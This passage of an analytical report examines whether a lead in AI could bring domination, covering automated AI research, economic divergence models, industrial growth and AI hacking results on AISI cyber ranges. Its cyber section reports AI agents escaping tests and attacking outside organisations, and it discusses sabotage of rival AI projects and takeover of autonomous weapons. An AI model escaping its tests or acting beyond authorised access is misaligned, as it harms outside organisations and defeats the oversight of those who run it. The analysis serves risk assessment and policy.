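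The record since then modestly supports Kokotajlo's argument. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI sees a new, faster trend in AI capabilities from early 2024. Epoch's estimates of how far open models lag behind did not shrink over the same period, so copying doesn't seem to have sped up along with progress. But this acceleration is much smaller than the one Kokotajlo had in mind, and several closed developers stayed close together throughout it, so none had the lead his argument requires.

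### How much research does AI do now?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels:

- At the bottom, level 0, AI has no part in the work.
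- At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or above.
- At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without any human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research at this level.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up developing future models.

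The index measures who does the work, though, not how fast it gets done. If the work that Claude leads had taken 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now took none, and everything else went at its old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the rest, but the index does not measure how much time that saves. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic hit this limit when human code review became the bottleneck. To get the fourfold speed-up in the worked example, AI would have to take over work that now fills at least three quarters of research time, even if it did that work instantly.

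OpenAI claimed in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers certainly use AI much more than they did. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump from late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had the model several weeks before its customers did. But spending doesn't measure how much research gets done, and $600 would pay for only four hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumes for speedrun contributors.

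Estimates of what all this does for productivity are far apart.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| Productivity reported by technical workers in a METR survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Outside estimate for Anthropic staff | About 1.55 times |

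Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the last figure as a low-confidence guess at how much faster the staff would have to work to achieve the same thing without AI. It expects that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The estimates could differ this much if AI writes a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. People also judge their own productivity poorly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

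Tests of research skill also give mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. Making original improvements is harder. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder describes the models' contributions as small.

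### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine such figures into a single test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. In simplified form, the condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

where *r* is the returns to research, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index, and 6.5 relates software efficiency to points on that index. With r at 1, *e* has to exceed about 0.15. Each new point of capability would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

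They compare this with Anthropic's recent experience. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, as staff reported, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. That is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is generous, so they conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Using Redwood's estimate of a 1.55-fold rise would lower the gain per point to about 3 per cent.

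This result is uncertain because the threshold depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The fourfold productivity claim would then pass the test, but Redwood's estimate would still fail. The loop also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation, which its authors call a loose first draft, averages over a period that began when AI barely helped researchers, so the most recent models may be worth more per point.

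In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and software, was to triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median forecaster at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. But that same month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Both could be right, since a system could do all the research and still run into diminishing returns.

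Rivals and governments might not see an acceleration coming. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. An organisation that wanted to keep its lead would have good reason to stop publishing figures on how much of its research was automated just as they became alarming.

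### Research that has to wait

A lead in AI research is useful for domination only if it produces advances in other fields. Some research needs little besides thought and computation. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a programmer can test new code by running it. By 2026, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, and anyone with the right chips can verify a new record. An AI can do this kind of research entirely within a data centre, trying something, measuring the result and trying again.

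Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to begin in fields like these and perhaps stay there for a while. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly while AI remained weak at less well-defined work. They add that progress could spread if an AI pursuing better benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help in every field.

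Other research depends on physical tests that take time. An AI might identify a promising battery material in an afternoon, but someone still has to make it and test whether it survives a thousand charging cycles. A medical trial has to follow patients for as long as the treatment takes to work or do harm. If a project needs one year of design and four years of testing, instant design only shortens it from five years to four. AI can also shorten the testing by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, running many tests at once, and replacing some tests with simulations. The time saved depends on how accurate the simulations are, and improving them often requires new measurements.

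AI development depends on land, electricity and construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better software would not have got those data centres built. A holder of exclusive access could use its existing chips more efficiently, but the delay would also give its rivals time to respond.

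Physical limits therefore affect some uses of a lead much more than others. A holder whose research suddenly sped up could have better software and hacking tools within weeks, but it would still have to manufacture and test new weapons.

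## From a research lead to economic dominance

A research lead brings no economic gain until somebody uses the results, and technology spreads through use. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out what would have to be true of AI for an early lead to grow rather than shrink. In a shorter essay of the same title, he gives two examples of leads that did not last. Britain lost its lead in industrial machinery despite trying to stop the technology from spreading, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors.

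Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance. A country only slightly richer than its rival may have such an advantage if the gap is bound to keep widening, but even a country ten times as rich doesn't have one if the gap is closing. Sytsma distinguishes this advantage from military and political control, since a very rich country can't necessarily make others obey it.

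### Three gaps that feed one another

The RAND model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can do any work a person can. Sytsma tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more work its AI does, and the hardware gap is how much more equipment it has for running AI. One gap can close while another stays open. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it seemed to match American models at a fraction of the cost, but this did not narrow the gap in data centres.

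Call these gaps x, z and h, and the gap in income y. All four are logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Technology: change in x = λx·x + β·z
- Deployment: change in z = λz·z + ρ·x
- Hardware: change in h = λh·h + μ·y

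If investment responds quickly to profits, y = x + z.

The three λs describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λx means that rivals copy the leader's technology; at −0.14, they close half the gap in about five years. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through use, ρ how much more widely people use better AI, and μ how much extra income turns into extra hardware. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, another term in the model slows deployment. In that case, h replaces z in the equations for technology and income, because only AI that is running earns income or improves through use.

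A lead can widen by itself in three ways:

1. AI speeds up research on better AI by more than copying can offset, which makes λx positive.
2. Wide use generates data and experience that improve the AI, which leads to wider use. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.
3. Income from AI pays for hardware, which runs more AI, which earns more income. He calls this the hardware moat.

The first is the economic version of the research loop. The other two don't require AI that can do research, and they can work even while rivals copy the technology.

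With plenty of hardware, the flywheel makes the gap diverge if βρ is greater than λx·λz. To see why, suppose the technology gap stays at x for a while. The deployment gap then settles at ρx/|λz|, where the push from better technology balances the follower's catching up. Experience from that deployment adds βρx/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|x. The gap grows if the first amount is larger. When hardware is short, the loop runs through income, and by the same reasoning the gap diverges if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ).

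Sytsma made up several cases to illustrate the model. In the "scaling wall" case, there is little research feedback, the AI learns little from use, and the follower catches up quickly. The "flywheel" case has equally little research feedback, but the AI learns very strongly from use. The "stable gap" case is in between.

| Case | Hardware | Force widening the gap | Force closing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
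| Scaling wall | Plentiful | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Closes |
| Flywheel | Plentiful | 0.81 | 0.04 | Diverges |
| Flywheel | Short | 0.09 | 0.02 | Diverges |
| Stable gap | Plentiful | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Diverges |
| Stable gap | Short | 0.01 | 0.015 | Closes |

The stable gap is stable only because hardware is short, and even then it closes so slowly that halving it would take about 30 years. In the flywheel case, a hardware shortage slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it. Measured in logarithms, the gap eventually doubles about every four and a half years with a shortage, compared with every year when hardware is plentiful.

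### Four thousand simulated races

No one has measured most of these constants for advanced AI, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader started with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About 21 per cent of the runs converged. About 51 per cent reached a hundredfold gap in income. To open a gap that large in 20 years from equal incomes, the leader would have had to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The other 28 per cent were diverging slowly, with the leader on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

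A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With a 3-month head start, 39 to 46 per cent of runs reached the hundredfold gap, depending on how quickly investment responded; with 24 months, 58 to 62 per cent did. But the share of runs that converged hardly changed. In this model, the constants determine whether a lead grows, and the head start affects only its initial size.

Technology reinforced itself in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs that reached it, 80 did so through the hardware moat and only 2 through the flywheel alone, because a successful flywheel usually ran short of hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology, though some runs took only 3, and about 14.5 years without it.

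Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of the draws. Within his ranges, any positive λx makes the gap diverge, whatever the other constants are. Most of the divergence therefore results from where he set the limits for λx, so the results do not show that a leader has an even chance of becoming a hundred times as rich.

The results depend heavily on the sign of λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reached the hundredfold gap. Only about 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx did. For a reader who gives self-reinforcing technology a 20 per cent chance and accepts everything else in the model, the chance of a hundredfold gap is about 20 per cent.

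The top of the range is also poorly supported. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate of how much automation could speed up AI research. He assumed that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up is unavailable to rivals, which gives a gap that widens by about 0.5 a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so once the leader's technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as its rivals', the gap in the model grows faster than the original estimate would justify.

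The model also assumes that the follower copies at the same proportional rate however far behind it is. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, some of the runaway gaps would level off at a large but finite size.

He then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it. Containment prevented such a gap in 19 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology and 1 per cent of the cases with it.

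Denial works poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma modeled it as weak. Even the strongest version lowers λx by only 0.06, which leaves most of the positive values positive. A policy that damaged the leader's research more would work better. The finding about timing seems more robust, because there is less accumulated advantage to undo when the gap is small. Strong denial applied early stopped about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing technology.

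### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson makes the bolder argument that the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Today's economies can use their output to make more machines, but not more workers. The argument is that if AI and robots did all the work, they could make both. More output would then mean more workers, who would produce still more output, so the growth rate itself would keep rising. Davidson illustrates this with a curve on which an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to accelerate growth much.

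When growth accelerates, an ordinary economic lead becomes enormous. Suppose one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year. The smaller country is about 14 years behind. If it follows the same path, it stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up. Once both economies double every two years, a 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

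Trade complicates this, because the United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and if the other countries trade with one another, they are effectively the larger economy and will outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in America's output relative to everyone else's would give it about 72 per cent. But Britain's rise from 1 per cent to 8 per cent over four centuries is weak evidence about whether a country that already has a quarter of the world economy could reach nearly three quarters.

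A coalition is more plausible. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output. But they would have to share the AI, or at least its benefits, and each might worry that its partners would later outgrow it. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country has a government to stop its members from breaking away.

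No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised equipment and expertise from many countries, including lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. If the leader stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of this expertise itself. Davidson imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. That would be a catastrophe today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

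He finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Advanced AI may also give followers more to copy. The leader has plenty of cognitive work to sell, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. American AI might therefore teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany, even if an American company took much of the profit.

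As with Kokotajlo's slow route, much depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. It might if followers can rent an AI as good as the one that designed the product. Followers also get another chance to catch up if the leader's AI research slows down before its factories have multiplied.

Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it makes a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to forbid sales that make its own citizens richer. He doubts that the United States would normally do this to other democracies, because it would conflict with many American values and make everyone poorer in the meantime. He thinks it more likely that an American-led bloc would exclude authoritarian countries by extending existing chip export controls. A small group that had seized power might also try this, especially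 if obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy for it.

Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this. His argument is about whether the leader's economy could grow enough if they left it alone.

### Factories that build factories

The holder has to turn its software lead into factories before rivals catch up, so the speed of physical growth matters. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this speed from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to forecast American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

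Binder asks how fast the economy could double if machines did all the work and all output were reinvested. With 2017 production methods, it would double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have nobody to staff them, a limit that robots would remove. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

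Leontief's success is some evidence for the method, but he was forecasting an economy that still had human workers. Binder has to assume that AI that can do every remote job could also control robots well enough to do every physical job. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the missing part is control. That makes the assumption reasonable, though it doesn't show that robots could run a chip factory or a mine unaided.

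Growth would be much slower in the first years than later, because today's economy makes few robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's simulation, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Construction times also suggest a slow start. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for semiconductor factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres.

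A lead of a few months therefore gives little advantage at first. While electricity generation takes four years to double, a six-month head start gives the leader about 9 per cent more electricity. Once output doubles every year, a two-year head start makes the leader's economy four times as large as that of a rival that started level. Becoming a hundred times as large would take a head start of between six and seven years. A shorter lead would be enough only if growth became much faster than Binder estimates. He thinks it would, because his calculation assumes no new technology and an automated economy would have vast numbers of AI researchers.

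Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder for a company than for a country. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Suppose a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, overtaking would take more than eight years. Davidson thinks a company could outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. He became somewhat more optimistic about its chances after publishing the argument, because the company might have far better AI by the time it began to build in earnest.

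Slow adoption matters for the same reason. Sytsma notes that smartphone adoption took about four years to rise from 10 to 50 per cent. Binder expects AI to spread faster, more like the arrival of skilled workers than the spread of cars, and argues that a few years' delay would only postpone the explosion. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether the explosion will happen, but it doesn't help a holder whose lead lasts six months. By the time most customers adopted advanced AI, they would already have several suppliers to choose from.

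### Land, energy and the Sun

Shortages of natural resources would probably not stop such growth soon. According to Binder, mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several times over. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double closer to every two years than every year.

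Land is a harder problem because nobody can manufacture it. Robots and power plants need sites, and governments and neighbours can refuse them. Binder replies that the work would move somewhere more welcoming, since the profits would be enormous. But then a holder can't count on keeping the new industry at home. If it has to build in other countries, their governments can tax the factories, regulate them or take them over.

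If the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing on Earth, others can eventually catch up. Davidson's second argument is that a leader could avoid this by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output and took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would keep a permanent lead in resources even after others matched its technology.

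Space could also make a smaller lead decisive, but only if the first country to arrive could take far more than its share. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Other countries would have good reason to resist if they anticipated this. The argument therefore explains how dominance could last better than it explains how a country would achieve it.

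### Selling the AI, selling what it makes, or keeping both

Most ways of earning money from AI also help rivals, so the holder has to decide what to sell.

The holder earns the most money, and earns it soonest, by selling access to the AI itself. Customers already have the factories, laboratories and sales staff that make AI useful, and the holder can learn from how they use it. If the holder has no serious competitor, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. But customers can distil the model, or use it to copy the holder's other inventions. They may also keep most of the profit if they can choose between several suppliers.

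The holder could instead use its AI privately and sell only the results, such as drugs, software or robots. A rival can analyse a drug without learning much about the AI that discovered it. It can learn more from robots and chips, and Davidson considers it unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a few and taking them apart. This approach also takes longer to make money. Software can go on sale quickly, but in most other industries the holder has to buy or build factories and find customers before it earns anything.

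Or it can withhold both, which protects its secrets best but earns nothing. Investors or taxpayers then have to pay for the chips, and any competitor with similar AI will take the customers.

| What the holder sells | Effect on income | Effect on its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI | Large and fast | Rivals can learn from the outputs and use the AI to catch up |
| Only products made with it | Slower, except for software | Rivals can study the products but not question the AI |
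| Neither | None from AI | Rivals have to rely on theft or their own research |

Income helps to maintain a lead, so secrecy that reduces income isn't always the best way to keep one. The stable-gap case from the RAND model roughly illustrates the trade-off. In that case, rivals would close half the technology gap in about 4.6 years if nothing else affected it, and the leader's advantage slowly fades. If the leader could slow copying so that this took 7 years, without losing any income, its advantage would start to grow. But if secrecy also halved the income it put into hardware, closing half the gap would have to take more than 17 years for the advantage to grow, or about 35 years if the leader also learned half as much from use. These cases are hypothetical, but they suggest that secrecy has to slow copying a great deal to be worth a large loss of income.

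The holder can avoid some of the loss by selling an older model and keeping the newest for itself, as developers already do for some months before each release. Rivals can then learn only from the older model. A holder with no close rival could sell a model a year behind its best, but if its rivals were as close as they were in spring 2026, it would lose its customers.

Countries have a further problem, because their companies can profit from sales that weaken the country's position. When an American company sells AI to a German manufacturer, the seller gets paid and the manufacturer gets better machines, but companies across Germany may learn something that reduces America's future share of world output. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales or demand higher prices across thousands of products, and it would risk losing the business to Chinese suppliers. A single company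 that controlled the best AI could decide for itself which sales to refuse, so Davidson thinks the spread of technology would be less of a problem for it. But it would start with far less industry than a country, and it would need its government not to interfere.

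## Cyber operations

A research lead could produce better hacking tools long before it produced new factories or weapons. An attacker needs a flaw in a network's software or setup to break in. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. A holder with superhuman hacking AI could find far more zero-days than its rivals and run enough copies to attack thousands of networks at once. How much power the holder gained would depend on what it did inside those networks.

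### What a monopoly on hacking could buy

Spying is the easiest use of superhuman AI in cyber operations. The holder of the AI has to get into a rival's network, stay hidden, and find what matters in a huge amount of stolen material, but its AI could read all of it. The holder could learn how far behind the rival is and whether the rival suspects anything. Access to the network can last for years, but it ends when the rival finds the intruder or replaces the system. Information about a rival's plans soon goes out of date, and a rival that knows about the spying can plant false information.

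Stolen research can stay useful after the theft is discovered, because the victim can't take the knowledge back. But whoever has the best AI would learn little from rivals' models. They would gain more from chip designs, manufacturing methods and the results of slow physical experiments, though they would still need the factories and equipment to use them.

The holder could also sabotage rival AI projects to prolong its lead. It might destroy a rival's models and data, or quietly corrupt the rival's experiments so that its researchers draw the wrong conclusions. Destruction is obvious, and a rival with offline backups can recover from it. Corrupting experiments could waste months of a rival's work, but the holder would have to understand the research well and stay hidden. With either method, the holder would have to delay every serious rival to keep its lead, including any it didn't know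 about.

Such a delay matters most during a burst of automated research. In the earlier example, a leader whose software efficiency doubled every 1.5 months was ahead by a factor of 6.3. Sabotage that set the follower back another 3 months would multiply that gap by 4, to about 25. If efficiency doubled only every 6 months, the same sabotage would multiply the gap by 1.4.

Attacks on infrastructure could cut off electricity, payments or transport. The attacker has to understand the particular equipment and reach the systems that control it, which operators often keep separate from their office networks. Engineers would repair the damage, so keeping a country disabled would mean breaking things faster than they can fix them. A leader might gain more by attacking his own country. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks critical infrastructure, lets a foreign power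 take the blame, and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Such powers could last for years, even if engineers restored the electricity within days.

Taking over automated weapons could bring the most lasting gain, because it would change who controls armed force. This would require an army that widely uses fully autonomous weapons, and none does yet. The attacker would have to disable some weapons and seize others almost simultaneously, before commanders could disconnect them. That sounds implausible for an army with many different systems, but Forethought argues that if one AI project designed most of them in a hurry, they might share code and therefore flaws. The attacker also wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening. Buying weapons from several independent AI developers would make this kind of takeover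 harder.

### The simulated networks

The best public evidence on AI hacking comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

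A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, some of the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

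Performance in cyber operations depends on computing power as well as on the model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind these ranges, compared seven models released over 18 months. Each time the researchers multiplied a model's computing budget by the same factor, its performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. A holder with plenty of chips could therefore get better performance from a model than a thief with few.

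Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How fast the skills are growing

AISI also estimates how long hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

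The new models did so well that the test could barely measure them. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text each model could process, which made the models comparable but understated what they could do.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar rate in a separate study that tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's doubling time as 5.7 months since 2024. The two studies use much the same method, so any flaws in it could affect both results.

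At AISI's February rate, the leader can do tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a rival 4 to 7 months behind can. This seemingly modest gap in skill can sometimes decide the whole result, because an attacker either gets into a network or doesn't.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first time it had put a model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the threshold in two ways, and a model has to meet only one of them:

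- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. While solving a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

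The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test Astra, gives a more mixed account in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its main test had 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Success rate in Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
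| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's classification, though the two companies may distinguish "hardened" from "fully hardened" differently. Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but barely better at evasion. The evasion result matters more for a would-be ruler because spying and quiet sabotage depend on staying hidden.

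### A harder network

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberate route in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

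AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. They also did original security research, forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments, which AISI had not seen in earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide might improve the results.

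Other features made the test easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had turned off some Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. Although nobody had planted a route, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

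The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on security. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

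AI agents escaped from tests several times in 2026 and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents were failures to control AI, but they also show that models can get into live, defended networks. They don't show how often a deliberate attack on a well-guarded military or AI laboratory would succeed.

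### Why a cyber lead perishes

Unlike a tank, a hacking tool may stop working once the enemy has seen it. Defenders who discover an attack can study how it worked, fix the flaw and look for the same method elsewhere. Flaws can also disappear before anyone uses them, because maintainers find them independently or replace the software. The holder may therefore lose a flaw whether it uses the flaw or saves it.

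Operators can make their most important systems harder to reach by disconnecting them from the internet, which forces an attacker to get in through equipment, removable drives or people. Layers of protection also make each flaw less useful. Astra found a flaw in a common browser during Irregular's tests, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Under normal settings, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

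Other people's AI improves as well. Haigh expects open-weight models to have Astra's cyber skills during 2027, and defenders could then run them privately to check their own systems for flaws. Attackers would have the models too, which could make networks less safe in general, but the holder would no longer be the only one able to find those flaws.

### Why it might last anyway

The holder's advantage depends on both how quickly it finds software flaws and how quickly others fix them. It can afford to lose any particular flaw if it keeps finding new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds 20 useful flaws a month and each stays useful for 12 months on average. It then has about 240 at any time. If better defence cuts the average to one month, it has only about 20, and it would need to find flaws 12 times as fast to get back to 240.

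Better models seem to find flaws that earlier ones missed. In Irregular's tests, Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had not, some in widely used software. If this continues, defenders who have fixed everything an older model can find would still be vulnerable to attackers with a newer one. The supply of flaws might eventually dwindle as software improves, but companies keep writing new software, increasingly with AI.

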